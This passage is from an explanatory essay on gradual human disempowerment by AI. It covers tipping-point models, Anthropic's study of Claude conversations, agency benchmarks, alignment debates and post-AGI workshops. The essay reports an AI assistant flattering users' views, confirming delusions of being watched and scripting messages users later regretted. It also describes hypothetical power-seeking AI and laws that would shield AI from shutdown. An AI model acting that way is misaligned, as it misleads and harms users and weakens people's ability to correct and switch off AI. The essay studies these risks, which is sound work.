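If b rises from 0.2 to 0.29, the autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the variance becomes almost ten times as large. So in principle, researchers could tell from these changes that two systems were becoming dangerously connected, without measuring the connection itself.

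The method has worked in some lakes. In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported that when they gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake, warning signals appeared more than a year before its food web finished changing. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised the same lake and stopped when the signals appeared, and the bloom of algae receded. These results are strong because the researchers changed the lake themselves, measured it constantly and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby.

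Historical records are harder to interpret. In 2008 Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. But they had chosen those periods because the climate changed, so their study doesn't show how often autocorrelation rose without an abrupt change following. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings later compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is guilty with the probability that they are guilty given the evidence.

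These signals sometimes give false alarms. Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman showed in 2015 that autocorrelation rose in a climate model as summer sea ice disappeared, although the model had no tipping point and the ice shrank smoothly. The signals can also fail to give useful warning of a real collapse, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found for honey bee colonies.

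Tipping points are especially hard to predict in connected systems, which are the ones that matter for gradual disempowerment. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where the first system to tip gives a warning but the system it tips next does not. If the economy tipped first, political data might look normal until shortly before politics followed. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several dimensions, warning signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. The standard method also assumes that conditions change slowly, but AI might change them faster than institutions can adapt.

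Societies also produce too little data. With 50 yearly measurements, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.06, so researchers could not reliably distinguish it from 0.99. Comparing many places might help, and *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) develops the mathematics of such comparisons for networks. But researchers would still need to measure influence the same way in each place.

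Even a perfect signal of lost resilience could fail to detect gradual disempowerment, because a society in which people had no influence might be extremely stable and recover quickly from every strike and protest. Critical slowing down could be a sign that people were about to lose their influence suddenly, but during a smooth decline, or after the loss, the data might look reassuring.

### Agents made of other agents

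The models so far represent the economy, the state and culture as quantities that rise and fall. Raymond Douglas wants a theory that also treats them as agents, made of smaller agents and with something like goals of their own. People shape institutions while institutions shape what people want and vote for, and Douglas thinks we miss this if we look only at the whole or only at individuals. Someone who looks only at the whole may wonder how humanity could lose control of a civilisation that consists of humans, and someone who looks only at individuals may conclude that more democracy would solve everything.

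He hopes for an extension of game theory that would work at every scale, from the drives within a person to a whole civilisation. One of his tests is whether it could explain why the US Constitution has not led to the centralisation of power. Many scholars would dispute that premise, since presidents have gained much power over the past century, but a good theory should explain this growth too.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supplies a small part of such a theory. It represents an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and combines agents by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one member of a pair gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Giving both members equal weight means taking the square root of each product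 before rescaling, which results in probabilities of about 31%, 38% and 31% for the pair. The pair's most likely outcome is therefore B, which neither member put first.

The mathematics covers dividing an agent into a fixed number of members. It doesn't settle when this works if nobody knows in advance who the members are, as is usual with real institutions. A government department might be divided into officials, offices or factions, and who seems to have influence could depend on which division is used.

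Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that evolution would act on them as a unit. Biologists have studied real mergers of this kind. The mitochondrion, which supplies energy inside our cells, descends from a free-living bacterium. Cells can't do without it, but it has lost most of its genes and can't leave. Serfs were in a similar position, since their landlords needed them but could stop them from leaving.

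Douglas suspects the full theory is so difficult that people may have to wait for trustworthy AI to work it out. They would then rely on AI to explain how to keep control of a civilisation that already depended on AI.

### Models that fit any story

Complex-systems scientists can study how losses pass from one system to another, which the other disciplines mostly leave out. But a model with enough adjustable links can produce almost any future. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) adapts equations that ecologists use for competing species. To simulate something like a collapse, it strengthens the destabilising links, weakens the stabilising ones and lengthens the delays. Its measure of instability then rises from just below 0 to almost 5 within 50 units of time. The paper does not claim to reproduce any historical collapse,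 and its result follows from the chosen numbers. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance applies here too, because a model cannot show the effect of a corrective loop that the modeller left out.

Definitions can create a similar problem. *Memetic Capture* (2026) defines its subject as AI displacing people from making and choosing culture until culture no longer serves them and they can no longer recognise the displacement. People who say in a survey that they feel in control of their culture could therefore be in control or completely captured. Researchers would need evidence that does not depend on people's impressions, such as whether a community can still keep a custom that recommendation algorithms do not favour.

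A sensible next step would be to measure single links before modelling whole civilisations. When a large employer replaces workers with AI, researchers could follow its town for several years, compare it with similar towns, and record whether local politicians become less responsive to the people who lost their jobs. Economists and political scientists already know how to do such studies, and complex-systems scientists could tell them which links matter most and how precisely to measure them. In the two-system example, researchers would only need to know whether b is above or below 0.3.

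## Technical alignment: measuring disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants

Technical alignment researchers have already closely measured one link, between an AI assistant and its user. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting what people believed, valued or did.

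### What counts as disempowerment in a conversation

Sharma's team consider someone disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not match her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her into thinking the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It could press her, without her noticing, to put the economy ahead of a forest she cares about. Or she could run short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, and submit something that doesn't express her view.

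Some common worries fall outside this definition. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered, since he can still see his situation accurately and act on his values. The definition also does not depend on whether people get what they value. Someone who values close friendship, understands her situation and puts effort into her friends would count as empowered even if she is lonely because they live far away.

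A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make harm more likely. The potential for reality distortion is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential is also severe for value judgment distortion if a user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and for action distortion if they leave it many decisions in different parts of their life.

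### How often it happened

The conversations took place on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with almost no relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software also grouped summaries of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

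Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even the rarest of these would affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

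The topic made a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate would therefore rise if people used Claude more often for personal matters, even if Claude's behavior didn't change.

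The rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because Opus can pass it by calling a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate. Errors also matter more for rare events. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 2,000 conversations, its mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion in the table. The team acknowledge that they can't offer precise estimates. For instance, the classifier that looked for users who treated Claude as their master also flagged some who wanted Claude to call them "Master".

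In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, which researchers call sycophancy, more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them got replies such as "CONFIRMED", then made larger claims. Others asked whether their partner was abusive or what to text a romantic interest, and Claude gave them a verdict or a complete script. Most of these users had asked for what they got, and few objected.

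Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, typically by sending a message it had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude.

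### Users liked the conversations that put them at risk

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma's team studied more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted, or made moral judgments, against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

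Asking people how much control they feel they have may be no more reliable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), whose corresponding author works at Google, reports that feeling increased agency often matters more to chatbot users than the qualities researchers traditionally thought important. It recommends studying how AI affects people's actual capabilities over time, as well as how capable they feel.

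Developers use human preferences to train their models, so these ratings could teach a model to disempower people. One part of this process is the preference model, an AI system that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train an assistant. To test one, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 prompts that invited a disempowering response, and kept the 360 that most often drew one in a trial run. They then collected 32 responses to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as the responses overall, so it did little to increase or reduce disempowerment on these prompts.

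Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. The data can't separate these explanations, because they don't show what the same users would have done with a different model.

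### Testing models with the same messages

A benchmark avoids this difficulty because every model receives the same messages. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models on six behaviours that they expect to support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
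|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
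| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

An AI model wrote 500 messages for each behaviour. Another model marked the assistants' responses, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it told a student the answer she had asked it not to reveal.

No developer's models did well on every test. Anthropic's supported agency most overall and scored 59.5% on deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. The two tests partly conflict, because deferring a decision requires a model to resist what the user asks for, while avoiding value manipulation requires it to go along with the user's values, even if she wants to base a decision on palindromes.

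Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. A change in users can't explain this drop, because the models received identical messages. The drop makes it more likely that the new models contributed to the rise in the rated conversations, though a simulated user who proposes a relationship is very different from a real user who gradually becomes dependent.

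Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to mark some of the responses. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, each person's marks agreed with the average of the others' at 0.32, so people agreed little about what supports agency. The AI marker agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

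Newer models still scored relatively low on user agency and cognition in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), particularly because they took on planning that users might have done themselves. They often encouraged healthy ways of coping with distress, but did poorly on some criteria for avoiding secrecy and avoiding claims to understand the user in a way nobody else could.

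*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found that, in about 250,000 conversations, the person led and the AI assisted 72% of the time, and the AI did most or all of the work in only 18.2%. Someone who directs the AI through every step of building an elaborate persecution theory is also leading, so researchers still need a separate measure of whether people end up believing and doing what they would endorse.

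### From one conversation to a whole society

None of these measures follows a person for long. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) suggests how to think about longer periods. Its index takes what someone could have achieved without an AI adviser and subtracts what she can expect to achieve with one, judging both by what she wanted at the start:

disempowerment = value alone − expected value with the adviser.

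If she could have reached 60 alone and can expect 50 with the adviser, her disempowerment is 10. The paper also tracks what she could still secure by her own choices, which can shrink as the adviser's influence grows, even while the adviser serves her well. Someone who has an honest assistant manage her savings might be richer than ever, but helpless if the company withdrew the assistant. The model leaves out changes in what she wants, which are central to value judgment distortion.

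Disempowerment is harder to measure in a society than in individuals, because a society can lose influence without a single harmful conversation. A clerk who has lost her job to AI might ask an assistant about a new tax law. The assistant explains the law accurately, asks what matters to her, and helps her write a letter to her representative that says exactly what she thinks. Sharma's team would find nothing wrong with this conversation. But if the government depends on revenue from AI companies and nobody needs the clerk's work, her representative can ignore her letter and similar letters from everyone else.

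Conversations can also harm people without reducing their collective influence over society. Suppose an assistant convinces an electrician that his neighbours are spying on him, and he confronts them, breaks off contact with his family and moves away. He has been badly harmed, but his new town still needs electricians, he still pays taxes, and his union can still strike. Thousands of such cases would be a public health emergency, but people would still have leverage because their work and taxes would still be needed.

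*Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much disempowerment in conversations. The two could still be connected. The paper predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams worked faster but their output reflected the human members' values less well, competition would spread work that nobody fully intended.

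The effect on a society also depends on whether the distortions point in the same direction. Suppose that AI advice shifts each of N people's opinions on some policy by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two people's shifts is ρ. The average opinion then shifts by an amount with standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With a million people and no correlation, the individual shifts nearly cancel, and the average typically moves by only a thousandth of σ. With a correlation of just 0.01, it typically moves by a tenth of σ. The published rates count conversations that carry a risk, so they don't show how correlated the distortions are. Anthropic could investigate this by checking whether Claude nudges people who ask about the same policy towards the same view.

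A more basic problem with conversation records is that they all include a person, while gradual disempowerment is largely about decisions that no longer involve one. When a company replaces its purchasing department with AI agents that negotiate with a supplier's AI agents, there is no user whose beliefs or values a classifier could check.

### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they need a stable arrangement in Phase 2 that lets them live well beside more capable machines. Technical alignment researchers disagree about how hard Phase 2 would be.

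Optimists expect aligned AI to do much of the work of preventing gradual disempowerment. It could warn people that they were losing influence, suggest better institutions, and negotiate for those who can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the research can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, but if people lost influence gradually, they would have time to understand the problem and powerful AI to help them fix it. If literally everyone was losing influence, everyone would have a strong reason to act.

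This last point is convincing only for the extreme case. If a few owners of AI companies kept their influence while everyone else lost theirs, the people best able to stop the process would have the least reason to. Waiting is also harmful if people lose their leverage before the evidence becomes clear.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines that everyone has an AI representative personally aligned to them. He thinks this would help at the margin, but states and corporations also pursue goals and would have AI too. He supposes that individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world today, corporations 20% and states 20%. If AI then doubled what individuals could do but multiplied what corporations and states could do by ten, individuals' share would fall to 23%.

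These multipliers are invented, but they illustrate the question the two sides would have to settle, which is whether individuals gain at least as much from AI as organisations do. If they do, personal representatives protect people. There is some reason for hope, since a good assistant helps most where people had no expert help before. But a corporation can run thousands of copies for every one a customer can afford, and it owns the data centre or can rent a large part of one.

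Another approach is to assume that alignment has succeeded in one specific way and look for what could still go wrong. Gideon Futerman (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit supervised the project. Futerman describes eight ways in which people might still permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation:

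- A few people keep control of the off-switches, and everyone else loses influence.
- Those in control give up the switches, perhaps because they love their AI systems or think it wrong to turn them off.
- Someone builds a power-seeking AI system anyway.
- Laws give AI systems a right not to be shut down.
- A culture that AI systems largely produce persuades people that they should not be in charge.
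- Society depends on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be a catastrophe.
- Organisations that ever use their off-switch lose out to those that never do.
- People never manage to coordinate a general shutdown.

The last two reinforce each other. Suppose the directors of ten companies all want to turn off the AI systems that run their firms and put people back in charge. Each company does best if the other nine go first, because it can then use its AI to take their customers. So nobody goes first, and all ten systems keep running even though the directors are able to turn them off.

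Futerman presents this as an early draft and gives no probabilities. The path with the power-seeking system also only loosely fits his assumption that a solution exists, since it depends on somebody not using that solution. The other seven paths are more interesting because the AI systems in them can be entirely obedient.

In a comment on the post, David Manheim questioned whether people have the control they would supposedly lose. Even today, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, and he doubted that AI was accelerating the loss of control more than concentrated wealth and power were. Krueger replied that he was inclined to see gradual disempowerment as the continuation of a historical trend, whereas Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. If Krueger is right, researchers should be able to find the trend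 in existing data, but if Duvenaud is right, past data could look reassuring until people were no longer needed.

### Aligning institutions together with AI

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) offers the most ambitious technical response. It argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with an organisation can still produce bad outcomes if the organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. It therefore proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. Duvenaud and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are among the 30 or so co-authors.

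The main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records only her clicks and scrolling. The company tracks daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure contains less information about what she wanted than the one before, so everyone can meet their targets while she scrolls late into the night and feels lonelier.

Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how researchers and institutions represent values. Economists and many AI developers use preferences, which record that someone chose A over B but not why. A preference for more scrolling looks the same whether it comes from friendship or addiction. AI developers also write values down as ordinary text, such as a list of principles, but text alone does not settle what counts as a value or how to apply it in a new situation. They propose "thick models of value",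 which would distinguish values from passing wants and record how values relate to each other and to the reasons behind them. An assistant with such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems that look after a person's values, follow social norms or negotiate, and to markets and democratic regulation. For example, AI systems might represent citizens in continuous regulatory negotiations, because elections and laws take years to respond to new technology. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

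The proposal by Edelman and colleagues would help most where institutions fail people by misunderstanding them. Kulveit and colleagues, however, attribute the failure to institutions no longer needing people. A government could understand its citizens' values perfectly and still ignore them. Edelman and colleagues recognise that incentives at one level can distort values at another, but giving institutions better information leaves open who would make a powerful one change its incentives. Political scientists have studied that question for much longer.

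### What alignment researchers can and cannot see

Technical alignment researchers deserve credit for raising the question of gradual disempowerment when economists and political scientists mostly had not. The original argument and the study of Claude conversations both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that evaluated the alignment of its models, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He therefore knew from experience what success at technical alignment would and would not achieve.

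Alignment researchers at AI companies can also run experiments that other disciplines can't. Anthropic, for example, could randomly assign consenting users to either the usual Claude or a version that helps them work out their own view before it offers one. After six months, researchers could compare how well the two groups made a difficult decision without AI. Unlike a study of past conversations, this would show whether the assistant caused any difference. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation or a model of their own, and the company has an interest in results that make its product look good.

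Their methods, however, use classifiers to assess transcripts and benchmarks to score replies, while treating jobs, laws and governments as fixed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone.

Competition also limits the remedies. A developer could train its assistant to send more decisions back to users, but the thumbs-up data suggest that some users would like it less and might switch to a rival. A trial could show how many users leave, but it wouldn't settle the market question of whether a company could afford to lose them, or the political question of whether the law should require every company to make the same change.

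## The post-AGI workshops of 2025 and 2026

Several of the people behind the gradual disempowerment argument started a series of workshops on the period after AGI exists, to get the disciplines to talk to each other directly. The third was held in May 2026. The series is a small test of whether the problem needs several disciplines. If it does, economists, political scientists and AI researchers who spend a day together should leave with questions or answers that none of them had when they arrived.

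### Three events in ten months

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first workshop in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, when many AI researchers were in the city for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement, the organisers hoped to draw on political theory, economics, history and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. The announcement's questions included whether giving each person a loyal AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems, whether people could keep values that put them at a disadvantage if competition left everyone with barely enough to survive, and what evidence could show which path society was on.

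The Schwartz Reisman Institute, the University of Toronto centre that supported the event, lists thirteen talks. The recordings total about two hours, including 52 minutes for the two keynotes. Ten of the other talks last between five and eight minutes, which is too short to defend an idea as well as state it.

Some of these short talks applied one field's knowledge to another's problem. Kirthana Singh Khurana, of the law faculty at the University of British Columbia, argued that companies and AI systems pose a similar difficulty because society has to keep both acting in the public interest. An audience member suggested studying how companies drift away from what their shareholders want and what people have done to stop it. Lawyers have a long record of such attempts, which few AI researchers have read. Liam Patell's reply to Morgan MacInnes about competition between states similarly drew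 on one field to address a problem in another.

Other speakers focused more directly on AI. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI systems behaving well, so that later models would learn from them. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities help states and which help citizens. According to Schaeffer, Barez considered four features of AI systems politically dangerous: they take in huge amounts of data, can't explain their conclusions, decide without a human, and act too fast for democratic oversight.

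The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) told applicants in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* that the event would assume that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it. The second assumption kept the day from becoming another debate about technical alignment. It also set aside the possibility that AI systems might resist the arrangements the speakers were designing.

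The third workshop took place on 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. Its themes were political economy, the roles AI systems might take on in society, and cultural and moral change. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was the first of the three to list sociology among the fields the organizers wanted.

The Vancouver recordings are online, and the organisers began to publish videos and transcripts from San Diego in January 2026. No summary or recording of the Berkeley event seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any announcement of a fourth workshop.

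### Who was on the programmes

The table counts speakers by the subject they trained in or mainly work on, and by their main employer at the time.

| | Vancouver | San Diego | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speakers** | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| AI and computer science | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Economics | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Political science | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sociology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law or psychology | 1 | 0 | 1 |
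| Policy and forecasting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Employer** | | | |
| University | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Company | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Nonprofit or public body | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Independent or unclear | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Several people could go in more than one row. Richard Ngo, a Vancouver keynote speaker, writes a good deal of philosophy but counts under AI because he has mostly worked on it. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, counts as a philosopher, as does Anders Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience but spent years at a philosophy institute in Oxford. Patell uses game theory but counts under policy because he works for an AI governance organisation. Samuel Hammond, who spoke on statecraft, counts as an economist although he works at a think tank. Stephen Casper, who spoke in Vancouver, was at both the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the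 UK government's AI Security Institute, and counts under universities. The forecasting platform Metaculus is legally a company, though one with a public purpose.

The Berkeley announcement doesn't list the speakers' employers, so that column is the least certain. Sean Lavelle, who was due to speak on military instability, is the one unclear case. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes Paul Christiano as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now mainly the leader of a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and both jobs fall in the same row.

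AI researchers had 13 of the 32 places on the three programmes, economists had two and political scientists had one. Counting Gabriel as a political scientist would give that field a second. None of the programmes included a sociologist, even though the organisers asked for sociology in the third announcement. The San Diego and Berkeley figures come from lists published beforehand, and such lists change. Four people on an early list for San Diego, including the physicist Max Tegmark, are missing from the later draft.

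The choice of venue explains part of this. An economist has little reason to travel to ICML or NeurIPS, and most AI researchers never go to the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association. But the Berkeley event was independent of any conference and its list was no more balanced, so the organisers' contacts probably matter as well. Some speakers in the policy and forecasting row also have relevant knowledge that the table doesn't show. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, for instance, spoke in Vancouver about where AI might concentrate wealth and in San Diego about what a universal basic income would involve.

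### One question across the three events

The best evidence that the workshops built on each other is a question from the opening keynote in Vancouver. Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether good people can compete with "locusts", beings that want only to use every available resource to make more of themselves. According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith distinguished two disadvantages of being good. An AI system with good values may take longer to build, and the values themselves may limit it, because an agent that refuses to do certain things has fewer ways to win.

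Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave an optimistic answer in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego*. He starts with plankton. A great many species coexist, although they compete fiercely in a mostly uniform ocean, where one would expect the best species to eliminate the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

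He then argues that competition also produced human values. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at cheats. Many animals have similar drives. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which people teach to their children. If competition produced these values once, it might produce similar ones among trillions of competing AI systems.

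Millidge lists conditions for this to happen:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain by trading with each other.
- Cheating is possible, since many values exist to prevent it.
- They remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they need rules of thumb such as "do not steal".

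He admits that AI systems may not meet all of them. For example, two systems might merge instead of trading, or they might be able to work out the best moment to cheat and so never need a rule.

The first condition is also a problem for people. If humans are much weaker than AI systems, the systems could learn to be honest and fair with each other and still have no reason to treat us the same way. Humans have had rich moral codes for thousands of years and have treated farm animals badly throughout. So even if Millidge is right, human-like values could survive while humans lose their influence. The draft programme included no evolutionary biologist who could have tested the comparison with plankton.

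The organisers of the Berkeley workshop took up the same question, asking whether there are "convergent notions of 'goodness'" and what they would mean for digital minds. AI researchers had been discussing this largely by themselves, but the organisers invited Michael Muthukrishna, a specialist in cultural evolution, to speak on how cultural evolution relates to alignment.

### An economist among AI researchers

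Anton Korinek's San Diego talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, shows more directly what a discipline can contribute. It shares its title with the conference volume he co-edited, and much of it restates his work on wages, but he also corrected claims that people in AI often make.

Sam Altman of OpenAI once suggested that the price of everything could halve every two years. Economists would describe this as productivity doubling every two years, or growing about 41% a year. As in Restrepo's model, workers' living standards would depend on whether their wages fall faster than prices. For a similar reason, Korinek dislikes the term "post-scarcity". Someone in 1800 might have called today's rich countries post-scarcity, since living standards have risen about twentyfold, yet people still have to pay for things.

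He also said that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, the kind that many people who forecast AGI do themselves and have in mind. AI that could do all of this work but had no robots would make that part of the economy far more efficient without dramatically raising growth, although it would make robots a very attractive investment.

Korinek compared the change to the Industrial Revolution. Before then, land was the scarce input, and the lords who controlled it had the power. Machines then made land less important and labour scarce, which made workers valuable. If AI makes labour easy to reproduce, something else will become scarce, perhaps energy or certain minerals, and its owners will do well. Political scientists can therefore ask who owns each likely bottleneck and how easily a government could tax it, which is more precise than asking whether "AI" will concentrate power.

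Korinek was just as frank about his own profession. He pointed out that Daron Acemoglu, whom he called the world's most cited economist, expects AI to add just 0.07% a year to growth, and concluded that this left more work for everyone else.

### What the organisers and attendees concluded

After the Vancouver workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. The best plan still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He did find historical comparisons useful, because they made people think about the future in concrete terms.

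He also wished he had pushed speakers to state more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because it looks amateurish. A precise hypothesis might be that a government will cut spending per pupil in state schools within ten years of getting a third of its revenue from AI companies. This may well be wrong, but a political scientist could look for comparable cases and an economist could question the revenue figure. They could do little with the vaguer claim that states will stop caring about citizens. Forecasting is a possible remedy, and Schaeffer's notes mention that Yelizarova's organisation was working with Metaculus on forecasts for its scenarios.

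Douglas was more hopeful after the San Diego workshop. He thought that nobody had a good answer to how the world could be pleasant for humans after AGI, but that people were at least beginning to converge on some useful perspectives and approaches. The lessons he listed included Korinek's point about relative prices, Millidge's point about values that animals share, and Yelizarova's warning that a proper basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive.

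The last of these started an argument online. Paying everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. One reader objected that superintelligent AI would make the world so rich that even 1% of the AI companies would be enough to pay for it. Douglas answered that growth might solve the problem, but the world would first have to get through a fragile period. A scheme set up in advance might not survive that transition, and people would have little leverage left to set one up afterwards.

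"Convergence" is a weak result in any case, because people who are invited to a workshop and must accept its assumptions to attend are likely to agree more than their professions do. Douglas described the attendees as self-selected. They still disagreed: some think alignment is easy and want to solve the remaining problems, while others think it is hard and hope these problems will persuade the world to halt AGI.

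Someone else who attended in December was less impressed, and found fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of a post-AGI world. This person attributed the gap partly to the difficulty of the questions, but mainly to nobody having the job of thinking about them. Korinek is an exception, since it is his job. But the draft programme had one economist and no political scientist, so much detailed discussion of economics or politics would have been surprising. A researcher can develop an idea for a workshop between other duties, but building a dataset or a model takes months of paid time.

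Duvenaud had also worried that the workshops would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation. The workshops seem to have had a similar effect on the attendees themselves. Douglas noticed that people mostly became less pessimistic when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves. He wondered whether this was a selection effect. Hard work is only weak evidence that a problem is solvable, so the people who became more pessimistic may have had the better reasons.

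### The other post-AGI workshop

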